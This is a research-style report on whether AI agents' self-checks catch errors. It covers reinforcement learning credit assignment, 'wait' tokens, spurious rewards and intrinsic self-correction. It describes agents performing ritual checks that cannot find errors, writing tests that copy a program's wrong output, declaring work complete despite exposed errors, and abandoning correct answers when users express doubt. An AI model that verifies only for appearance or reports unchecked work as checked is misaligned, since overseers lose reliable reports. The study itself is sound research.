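# Do the checks that AI agents learn to perform catch errors?

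## What separates a real check from a ritual?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it takes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, reads the result and chooses the next action. Agents often end a task by checking their work. Suppose an agent has to fix a calendar program that gives the wrong weekday for dates after 29 February. It edits the faulty function, writes "let me verify", runs a short script, finds nothing wrong and submits the fix. The check may have protected the result. But the script may also have been unable to reveal a mistake, and the agent might have submitted the same fix regardless.

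The record of the attempt does not show whether the check was real or a ritual, since a good check of correct work and an empty check of any work both end without an objection. To tell them apart, one has to ask what would have happened if the repair had been wrong. Would the script have given a different result, and would the agent have gone back to the function because of it? If both answers are yes, the check was real, because it responds differently to wrong work and right work and its result changes what the agent does next. A ritual check looks the same in the record but has little or no power to find errors or change the outcome. Actual checks can fall anywhere between these two extremes.

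The word "ritual" comes from the accounting scholar Michael Power, whose book *The Audit Society* (1999), subtitled *Rituals of Verification*, argued that society's new demands on audits "live uneasily with their operational capabilities". Power did not claim that auditing is inherently empty, and in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) he allowed that it may add value. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) takes up critics' complaint about a tendency to "sample on the dependent variable", that is, to study the places where the suspected effect already shows. A collection of AI agents' emptiest checks would have the same fault.

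### Agents, runs and the forms a check takes

A run is one complete attempt at a task, with all its reasoning and actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may end by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, the words "Let me verify" are part of the record, and they don't show whether the verification improved the outcome.

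Here, a check is any step whose stated purpose is to find errors in work already done. Checks take three forms. In a recheck, the model goes back over its own reasoning or works out an answer again. A test runs the work and compares the result with the expected one. In a review, the same agent or another one reads the finished work.

Developers can ask for such steps in their instructions, but the steps also appear without anyone asking, because of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts, and the better-scoring ones become more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version now common for mathematics and code, in which a program checks the result and gives a positive reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1*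 (2025), the model earned reward for a correct final result and for putting its reasoning and answer between the proper tags, but training did not score the reasoning itself. Verification and reflection still appeared. The word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the model's reasoning, and over the whole of training its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

So checking and success increased together. That does not show that checking caused the success, because a correct run earns the same reward whether or not its check could have caught an error. The same is true of outcome-based selection in general, where agents are trained or chosen by whether the final result succeeds, without scoring the steps.

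### What a check adds to accuracy

Let *a* be accuracy before the check, the share of tasks on which the work is already right. Four further quantities then decide what the check is worth:

- *d*, the detection rate: the share of wrong work that the check flags.
- *f*, the false alarm rate: the share of correct work that the check flags.
- *r*, the share of flagged errors that the agent goes on to repair.
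- *b*, the share of flagged correct answers that the agent spoils by changing them.

Wrong work makes up 1 − *a* of the total. The check flags *d* of it, and the agent repairs *r* of what the check flags. Correct work makes up *a*, of which the check wrongly flags *f*, and the agent spoils *b* of that. The change in accuracy is the difference:

net gain = (1 − *a*)·*d*·*r* − *a*·*f*·*b*

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) gives the same identity in different notation, for models that revise an answer when their confidence in it is low. It also shows that for a gain, *d*/*f* must exceed *a*·*b* / ((1 − *a*)·*r*). This threshold rises as the agent gets better, because there is less wrong work to repair and more correct work to spoil.

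An older result shows how much this matters. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked models of that time the same questions twice and measured the share of right answers that stayed right (1 − *f*·*b* in the notation above) and the share of wrong answers that became right (*d*·*r*). On grade-school math problems, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and corrected 23.9% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. It had so few wrong answers that correcting them added only about 1.5 points, while the right answers it changed to wrong ones subtracted about 3.0. The much smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct changed a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% because it started with many more errors and corrected 44.9% of them.

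In newer data too, models that reconsider their answers correct many errors and introduce many new ones. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered each question once and then again with a cue to reconsider. On mathematics, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong, a net rise of 8.4 points. On crosswords, the counts were 5,380 and 5,004, a net rise of under half a point. Counting only the crossword corrections would miss almost as many new errors.

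Coding agents also sometimes spoil correct work. *Termination Lag* (2026) tracks what they do after they first reach a correct patch, meaning a set of edits that passes the benchmark's own tests. Verification takes up 48–63% of the remaining steps, and 1–8% of the runs that reach a correct patch end with an incorrect one. Not every late edit follows from a check, so the second figure is an upper limit on the share of these runs in which checking ruined the final patch.

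The product *d*·*r* can be low because the check misses errors or because the agent can't fix the errors the check finds, and these two problems need different remedies. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) therefore splits self-correction into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first wrong step, and producing a correct solution. In the formula, *r* covers the last two.

### Why silence proves little

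In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, an agent gets 800 right before checking, so *a* = 0.80. The false alarm rate is 0.02, and the agent repairs half of the flagged errors and spoils half of the flagged correct answers.

If this agent has a poor check, with *d* = 0.10, the check flags 20 of the 200 wrong results and 16 of the 800 right ones. The agent then repairs 10 of the wrong results and spoils 8 of the right ones. The net gain is two tasks in a thousand, or 0.2 percentage points, and 96.4% of the checks raise no flag.

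With a good check, *d* = 0.80, the agent has 160 flagged errors to work on and the same 16 false alarms. It repairs 80 and spoils 8, a gain of 7.2 points. Yet 82.4% of these checks raise no flag. Someone reading a sample of runs with either check would see that the agent usually looks over its work, finds nothing and moves on, though the gain from the good check is 36 times as large.

The comparison is even harder when the agents differ. The table also includes an agent that is right 95% of the time before it checks, with the other rates unchanged.

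| Accuracy before the check | Detection rate | Net gain, in points | Checks that raise no flag | Share of unflagged work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.10 | +0.2 | 96.4% | 18.7% |
| 80% | 0.80 | +7.2 | 82.4% | 4.9% |
| 95% | 0.10 | −0.7 | 97.6% | 4.6% |
| 95% | 0.80 | +1.05 | 94.1% | 1.1% |

When the better agent uses the good check, it raises no flag 94.1% of the time, close to the 96.4% for the weaker agent using the poor check. The poor check helps the weaker agent a little but harms the better agent's results. The last column, which shows how often work is wrong when a check raises no flag, is a better measure of how much to trust that result. The weaker agent's work is wrong 20% of the time before any check. That figure falls to 4.9% when the good check raises no flag, but only to 18.7% when the poor check raises none, which is almost no reason to trust the work more.

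Engineers often rely on checks that rarely find a problem. Anthropic, for example, recommends keeping a set of tests for tasks that an agent already handles. Nearly 100% of these tests should pass, but they are still real checks because they can catch a change that breaks something.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what reasoning models do after they first reach an answer to a mathematics problem. It found that over 90% of the later rechecks are confirmatory, meaning that they leave the earlier result standing. Corrective rechecks, which replace a wrong result with a right one, are rare. But a good check of a capable model will also be confirmatory most of the time, because most of the answers it checks are right. A confirmatory recheck is evidence of a ritual only when the answer it leaves standing is wrong, so the wrong answers have to be examined separately.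 More generally, *d* can be measured only on work known to be wrong, whether the errors arose by themselves or an experimenter inserted them.

### Three ways a check fails

A check that cannot tell right from wrong flags wrong results no more often than right ones, so *d* is no higher than *f* in the formula. Such a check lowers the accuracy of an agent that is usually right. If *d* and *f* are both 0.02 in the example of 1,000 tasks, the check flags 4 wrong results and 16 right ones. The agent repairs 2 of the wrong results and spoils 8 of the right ones, and accuracy drops by 0.6 points.

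*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program stage by stage, comes close to this case. It grades the agents with hidden tests that they never see. When some runs at the same stage of the same task ended with the agent's own test passing and others ended with it failing, the average pass rate on the hidden tests was 52.9% for the runs that passed their own test and 47.9% for those that failed it. With a gap of only five points, an agent that stops because its own test has passed has learned very little from it. Results were worse in stages that came right after a failed one. The agent's own test still passed at the end of 713 of these stages, but only 24.5% of those 713 passed the hidden tests.

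A second failure is that the check repeats the error it should find. In the calendar example, suppose the agent's repair still skips the leap day, so the program gives Tuesday for 1 March 2028, which will be a Wednesday. The agent runs the program, sees "Tuesday", and writes a test that requires "Tuesday". The test passes and would catch a later change that made the program print "Friday", but it can't detect the skipped leap day. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt for agents that audit their own patches, which describes this as the most common way for a wrong patch to survive review: to "read the expected answer off what the current code returns". The prompt instructs the agent to derive the right result from the problem statement before looking at the program's output again. It gives no count to support "most common".

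*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that verifiers often share the worker's information. A model that misread the task still has that misreading in its context when it checks its work. A check's detection rate therefore depends on the kind of error. The same paper cites an experiment in which agents' tools were made to malfunction. Agents flagged the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. If most of the errors tested are easy to spot, a check's average detection rate can hide its failures on the hard ones.

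A check can also expose errors that nobody acts on, in which case *r* is close to zero, whatever the value of *d*. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) allows for this when it classifies the checks that command-line agents run. It counts a check as exposing an error if the output visibly contradicts a requirement of the task, even when the agent at first fails to notice. Other checks support a pass, and some yield no usable result, for example because the command timed out or was malformed. If an agent prints a file with a missing column and then declares the file complete, its check exposed the error, but the agent ignored it.

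In *FeatureArc*, too, agents usually dismissed a failing self-test. But the same data suggest that the trouble often starts earlier. After a failed stage, agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so they had much more trouble noticing errors than repairing them.

### Value that does not come from finding errors

A step can fail as a check and still be useful, most simply because it gives the model more computation. A model that reconsiders a mathematics problem may just solve it again at greater length and do better, without finding an error in its first solution. This could explain part of the mathematics gain in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. Merely sampling a second answer would turn about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, which is nearly what happened on the crosswords, so the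 mathematics gain must come from something other than chance. But longer work on the problem would explain that gain just as well as finding an error would.

A second pass also gives the model another chance to write its answer in a form that the grading program can read. Chen, Qu and Wang separated this effect from real changes of answer. In their five comparisons on two very large models, accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points after revision, but the net gain was zero on questions where the grader could read both the original and revised answers. They call this evidence lower-powered than the rest. Still, it suggests that a rise in accuracy after a recheck is not proof that the recheck caught mistakes.

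Agents also use tests to find out what a program does. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted the statements in test files that coding agents wrote while repairing real software. An assertion fails if its condition does not hold, while a print statement only displays a value. All five models compared wrote more prints than assertions. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on average about 20 prints and 5 assertions. A displayed value can reveal an error only if the agent knows what the value should have been and checks for it. Much of this testing is closer to exploring the program, which may be sensible when the program is unfamiliar but should not count as verification of the repair.

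Rechecks that change nothing may still be useful for training other models. Kang and colleagues cut correct solutions off after the first, second and so on up to the sixth time an answer appeared, then trained two small models on equal amounts of text from each version. Models trained on the versions with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the versions with one. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right more often, and 0.3 from anything the models did afterwards. Kang and colleagues suspect that the longer solutions show several routes through the same problem. If so, a developer who removed the rechecks from the training text because they seldom correct anything would lose accuracy.

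## How can rewarding success produce checks that do not check?

Outcome-based training scores a run once, at the end, after the model has made thousands of choices. Working out how much each choice contributed to the result is called credit assignment. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a baseball win, which might have been caused by practice, that morning's breakfast or a pair of lucky socks. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes the methods now common for language models, raise the probability of every action that came before a reward, whether or not it contributed. A recheck that could never have found an error can therefore get credit when the run succeeds.

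### How a recheck gets credit

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a policy gradient method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt, or run, earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A run's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. (Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.) Training then raises the probability of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in runs with a negative advantage. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, every token in a run gets the same advantage.

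Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times. Five runs contain the phrase "let me verify" and a recheck, and four of those are correct. The other three contain no recheck, and two of them are correct. The mean reward is 6/8, or 0.75, so each correct run has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong run −0.75. The advantages add up to 4 × 0.25 − 0.75 = +0.25 for the runs with the phrase and 2 × 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.25 for the runs without it.

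Training on this group therefore makes the model more likely to recheck. If the model faced the choice at the same point in all eight runs and wrote the phrase with probability *p*, the push on the log-odds of the phrase is proportional to (1 − *p*) × 0.25 + (−*p*) × (−0.25), which is 0.25 whatever *p* is. The calculation doesn't include what the rechecks did, so the four in the correct runs may have caught errors or merely repeated correct work. The difference may also be due to chance, since moving one failure from the runs without a recheck to those with a recheck would change the sums to −0.75 and +0.75.

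### Why an idle recheck should not spread

However, chance works in both directions. If the rechecks have no effect, the two failures could have fallen on any two of the eight runs, which gives 28 equally likely pairs.

| Where the two failures fall | Pairs | Summed advantage of the runs with a recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Both on runs without a recheck | 3 | +1.25 |
| One on each side | 15 | +0.25 |
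| Both on runs with a recheck | 10 | −0.75 |

Training pushes the idle recheck upward in 18 of 28 cases, but the downward pushes are larger. The average push is exactly zero, so the pushes cancel over enough groups.

Exact credit gives the same result without the noise. The true advantage of a step is the chance of success after taking it, minus the average chance of success at that point. A recheck that changes nothing leaves the chance of success unchanged, so its advantage is zero and training does not reinforce it. Alipov and colleagues work on a method, hindsight credit assignment, that in principle neither reinforces nor discourages such actions. They also note that ordinary policy gradients reach the best behaviour in the limit, though perhaps slowly. Some newer methods for language models, such as *AMR-SD* (2026), replace the uniform advantage with a separate value for each token.

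In one experiment, outcome rewards removed a checking phrase altogether, which is a serious objection to the simplest explanation, that rewarding success directly produces empty checking. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait". The model then wrote the word about 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it did not write the word once in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

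But a zero advantage doesn't discourage a step either. A model that already makes useless rechecks can keep making them, and they can become more common if something other than usefulness reinforces them.

### Most rechecking starts in the training text

For a time, many researchers thought that reinforcement learning had created the habit of checking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training, when the model's ability to reconsider earlier work seemed to emerge. *SRPO* (2025), another large reinforcement learning project, found little checking early in training and steadily more later, and treats this as a sign that the model had developed self-verification. Such counts show that training made checking more frequent, but not that training created it.

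*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek used as the starting point for R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics problems. The base model already produced "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) studied pretraining, the stage in which a model only learns to predict text. It gave models reasoning that led to a wrong answer and measured whether they could still solve the task. The models showed this kind of reflection consistently during pretraining.

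A base model may also be able to reflect far more often than it does. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared a small base model with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On its own, the base model reflected in 0.6% of its answers. When they gave it the fine-tuned model's reasoning up to just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases.

The same experiments tested how reflection affected performance. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues took the model's internal activations just before a "wait", subtracted the activations at similar tokens that were not followed by reflection, and used the average difference to strengthen or suppress reflection. Strengthening it improved results on reasoning benchmarks by up to 12%. Suppressing it shortened the output by more than 32% without a significant loss of accuracy. Much of the models' reflection was therefore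 unnecessary, though more of it sometimes helped.

Kou and colleagues ran the broadest test of where the word "wait" comes from. They followed 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens in 17 of the runs. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it. By contrast, when developers fine-tuned 14 such base models on reasoning texts, 13 of the resulting models used the word. In the open model OLMo-3, it was almost absent after pretraining but appeared 4.03 times per thousand tokens after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning texts.

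Imitation of training text is therefore the best-tested cause of models' habit of writing "wait". The evidence covers only the word, and a model can recheck its work without writing it. How often a model writes "wait" also depends on later reinforcement learning. The released reinforcement learning recipe for OLMo-3 raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13 per thousand tokens, and one solution contained 36 occurrences, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1." When Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO from the same base for 400 steps, the rate fell slightly.

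### What grows when the reward carries no information

Random rewards are a good test because they cannot favour a behaviour for being useful. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems by 29.1 percentage points, compared with 24.1 for rewarding wrong answers and 21.4 for rewarding answers by coin toss.

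Part of the explanation was a habit the model already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and then the code's supposed output, although it could not run code. With random rewards, the share rose as high as 95.6%. This "code reasoning" resembles a ritual check because it looks like the record of a computation that never took place, though it is not a check in the sense used here.

The habit of writing code happened to help this model, whose answers before training were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. It does not help every model. When Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell by 21.6 for Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. An informative reward can eventually reduce a habit that a random one leaves in place. Correct rewards sharply increased the Qwen model's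 use of code at first, but it declined again as the model got better at reasoning in plain language.

Shao and colleagues traced the growth to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20% of the old value, a token at 0.50 can rise by 0.10, but a token at 0.01 can rise by only 0.002, so an update can strengthen common habits more than rare ones. In their experiments, the steady gains disappeared when they turned clipping off.

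Others disagree about the cause:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen models but not on Llama, and attributed them to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise describes random rewards as activating memorised shortcuts.
- *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found gains on Llama for two kinds of task, although Llama almost never reasons in code. Code reasoning therefore cannot be the whole explanation.
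- Chen and colleagues calculated that the clipping bias is too weak to be a meaningful learning signal. They argue instead that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model, because it produces fewer wrong answers that could win a reward by luck.
- Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw gains on newly generated problems, which leaked test data cannot fully explain. They also trained two stages of the same model on identical runs with identical random rewards, and the later stage gained more. Damage from lucky wrong answers cannot explain that difference, because both stages received the same ones.

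The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* keeps the clipping explanation and stresses that the effect depends heavily on the model, a point on which the replies largely agree. None of these experiments measured rechecking. They show that a conspicuous habit can become more common under rewards that carry no information about its value. The same could plausibly happen with rechecks that don't check anything, in a model that already does them.

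### Other pushes that do not depend on usefulness

Sampling noise cancels out over enough groups, but a training run contains a limited number of them. Mao and colleagues repeated one random-reward experiment 16 times. The average gain was 4.5 points, but one run went from 13.5% accuracy to 80.0%, evidently through luck alone.

Large batches reduce this effect. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) corrupted the rewards and measured how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1, but flipping the same share according to answer length reduced it to 0.29. Errors cancel across problems unless they follow a common rule, in which case they add up. For the same reason, noise alone is a weak explanation for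 a recheck that becomes common across many independent training runs.

Habits can also spread from problems where they help to problems where they don't, because all problems share the model's parameters. Wilson and colleagues found that a problem's own runs account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest comes from other problems in the batch. If rechecking helps on hard problems, the model may begin to recheck easy ones, where there are few errors to find. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning raised the rate of "wait" from 5.03 to 7.37 per thousand tokens on a hard mathematics contest, and from 4.62 to 17.10 on grade-school problems. These figures are suggestive, but the experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

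Rechecks may also become more common because they accompany good reasoning, even if they don't contribute to it. Suppose a model sometimes works step by step and sometimes jumps to an answer, and that its careful runs succeed more often and tend to end with a recheck. Training that makes careful work more common will then make rechecks more common too, even if they never find an error. Crediting each step exactly for its contribution would not prevent this, because the careful steps would still be reinforced and the model would still recheck after them by habit. This explanation is only plausible so far, because these experiments do not separate the recheck from the reasoning before it.

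Finally, the reward may come from a person or a model that gives higher scores to work that shows checking. An idle recheck then has a positive advantage, because it raises the score without improving the work. Wilson and colleagues compared updates from a learned reward model, which scores answers by learned preferences, with updates from correct labels. The reward model scored 0.982 on their measure, a small deviation that larger batches would not remove. They did not test whether the reward model favored checking, so the link to rechecks is again only plausible. The evidence on graders misled by reported checks is separate from this study.

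### Outcome rewards can also improve a check

Shared credit can also help. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's work into producing an answer and deciding whether to accept it or try again. Since every token gets the same advantage, a good decision to try again gets as much credit as a good calculation. According to the paper's analysis, when a model is trained by imitation instead, the few tokens of the decision have little influence compared with the hundreds of tokens in the solution.

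They tested this on multiplication, training one model by reinforcement learning on outcomes and another to imitate solutions that contained reflection. Both did well on easy problems. When multiplying a three-digit number by a six-digit number, the reinforcement-learning model was right 90% of the time and the imitation model 49%. With a nine-digit number instead of a six-digit one, they were right 34% and 0% of the time. On these harder problems, the reinforcement-learning model still rejected 40–60% of its wrong answers, while the share rejected by the imitation model fell towards zero. Both models almost always kept their right answers.

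Even an imperfect check of this kind is useful when the first answer is usually wrong. Suppose a model is right on 20% of its attempts, accepts every right answer, rejects half of the wrong ones, and tries again after each rejection. Its final accuracy is 0.20 / (1 − 0.80 × 0.50), or 33%. If it never rejects an answer, its accuracy stays at 20%.

Kou and colleagues found a more mixed improvement in OLMo-3. They gave the model the start of a solution, either correct or with an arithmetic error inserted, and counted how often it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the faulty starts and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. "Wait" became a better signal of an error, although it also appeared more often after correct starts. The test does not show whether the model then corrected the error.

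### Rare errors and free words

The multiplication experiment may have favoured a real check because the untrained model made so many mistakes. As a model improves, rewarding success favours a good check less. The good check from the earlier example adds 7.2 points at 80% accuracy but only 1.05 at 95%. Above about 97.6%, the check lowers accuracy, so rewarding success would discourage it.

GRPO also learns less from easy problems, because when every run in a group succeeds, every run has an advantage of zero. If each of eight runs is right with probability 0.80, all eight succeed in about 17% of groups. The share rises to 66% at 0.95 and 92% at 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the signal in the remaining groups, but it cannot create a signal when all the rewards are equal. A check that detects rare errors therefore gets little reinforcement, and a model may keep the phrasing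 of a check but stop getting better at finding those errors.

A reward for correctness alone does not penalize extra words. This removes the most obvious reason for an idle recheck to disappear, though it does not make the recheck more common. Suppose the developers subtract 0.02 from the reward for the tokens that a recheck uses. The idle recheck now has an advantage of −0.02, and training removes it. At 80% accuracy, the good check still raises the reward, because the 0.072 it adds exceeds the penalty. At 95% it adds only 0.0105, so training removes it too, unless the model learns to recheck only the answers that are likely to be wrong.

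Pressure to shorten answers did not cause "Wait" to disappear from the fine-tuned model. The original limit of 3,072 tokens did favor shorter answers, because nearly half of the model's answers reached it and earned no reward. But the word also disappeared when Kou and colleagues raised the limit to 8,192 tokens. The experiment therefore does not show how a length penalty affects idle and useful rechecks, and this report only calculates that effect.

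## Can a model find its own mistakes when asked to look?

The most direct way to test whether a model can find its own mistakes is to give it back an answer it has finished and ask for a review. The model gets no search results, test output or hints about whether the answer is right, so any correction has to come from the model itself. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. Unlike the rechecks that reasoning models make on their own, this review is requested and happens after the answer is complete.

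### Early gains depended on an answer key

By 2023, several methods seemed to show that such reviews raised accuracy considerably. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that two of these methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The experimenters had therefore detected the errors for the model, which revised only wrong answers and could never spoil a right one. In the formula for net gain, this sets *d* to 1 and *f* to 0.

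Huang and colleagues ran the reviews with the answer key and then without it. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviews with the key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
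| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5 could have made most of its 13.9-point gain on common sense without any insight into its errors. Each question has five options, and the model had up to two further tries. Guessing at random among the untried options would correct half of the wrong answers and bring accuracy to about 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues raised two further objections. The first is that a review uses extra model calls that could have gone to something else. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated math problems over two rounds, using nine responses per problem, their accuracy was 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The second is that, in a constrained writing task, the review prompt spelled out requirements that the original prompt had left vague. With a clearer original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and the review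 lowered the score to 75.1.

### Finding an error is harder than fixing it

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested separately whether models can find an error and whether they can repair it. The researchers collected step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and asked five models to name the first wrong step. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct. For four of the puzzles, people without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were, so the task was not ambiguous. Asking the models to judge every step separately was not a clear improvement, because they then reported errors in more of the solutions that had none.

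For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of its first error and had it continue from there with a different step. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, it corrected 43.9% of the wrong solutions but made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. When it restarted from a random step instead, it corrected 20.4% of the wrong solutions, slightly less than half as many as when it knew the location.

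So these models struggled mainly to detect errors, and they repaired a respectable share of the errors that someone else had found. But Tyen and colleagues calculated that, with these repair rates, a model's accuracy would rise to 68.6% if it started at 50%, and fall to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

### What a challenge does to a right answer

Users often ask a model to review its answer by expressing doubt. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered questions and then had their answers challenged, whether right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%.

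GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers but only 10.4% of its right ones, so the changes were not random. But 88.4% of its answers were right to begin with, so changes to right answers removed about 9.2 percentage points of accuracy, while changes to wrong answers could have added at most 3.5. Abandoning a right answer is also easier than finding one. Two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned about 42% of their right answers when challenged, but moved from a wrong answer to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases.

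The wording of the request matters because a challenge also hints that the answer is wrong. In the FlipFlop experiment, "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9 points. A model can change its answer in response to the second question without looking for an error.

Later models react very differently to being challenged. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and tried two challenges separately on each answer. The table shows how many questions three of the models got right.

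| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |

The FlipFlop finding that every model loses accuracy when challenged no longer holds. When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro corrected seven wrong answers and changed two correct answers to wrong ones. A difference that small could be chance, but its accuracy clearly didn't fall sharply. GPT-5.2 did lose accuracy, correcting six answers and spoiling 72.

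Even that result may not describe GPT-5.2 in general. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) challenged models over eight rounds and classified the cases in which they gave up correct answers, 441 for Claude 4.5 and 92 for GPT-5.2. It describes GPT-5.2 as firmly anchored. A model's response to doubt seems to depend on the questions and the form of the challenge, so a single test of this kind is weak evidence about its ability to find errors.

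### Ability and activation

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the model has to continue a reply of its own that already begins with the wrong answer. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it was able to correct the error but failed to use that ability.

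Tsui measures the gap with a ratio:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57.2%. A blind spot of 0% would mean the error's position made no difference, and 100% would mean the model never recovered from the error in its own reply.

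Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions containing real errors made by other models. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a related effect in models that grade work. They rate the same output as more correct when the prompt presents it as their own, and reasoning models do so too.

Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On grade-school problems with an inserted reasoning error, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% that the models reached when the error was in the user's message. "Wait" doesn't indicate where the error is, so the models must already have been able to find it. But every item in the benchmark contained an error, so the experiment doesn't show how often the word would lead a model to change a right answer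 to a wrong one.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training text. In five common datasets for fine-tuning chat models, the median example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170. This fits the evidence that models learn to write "wait" largely from reasoning texts. Reasoning models had blind spots near zero, and some were negative.

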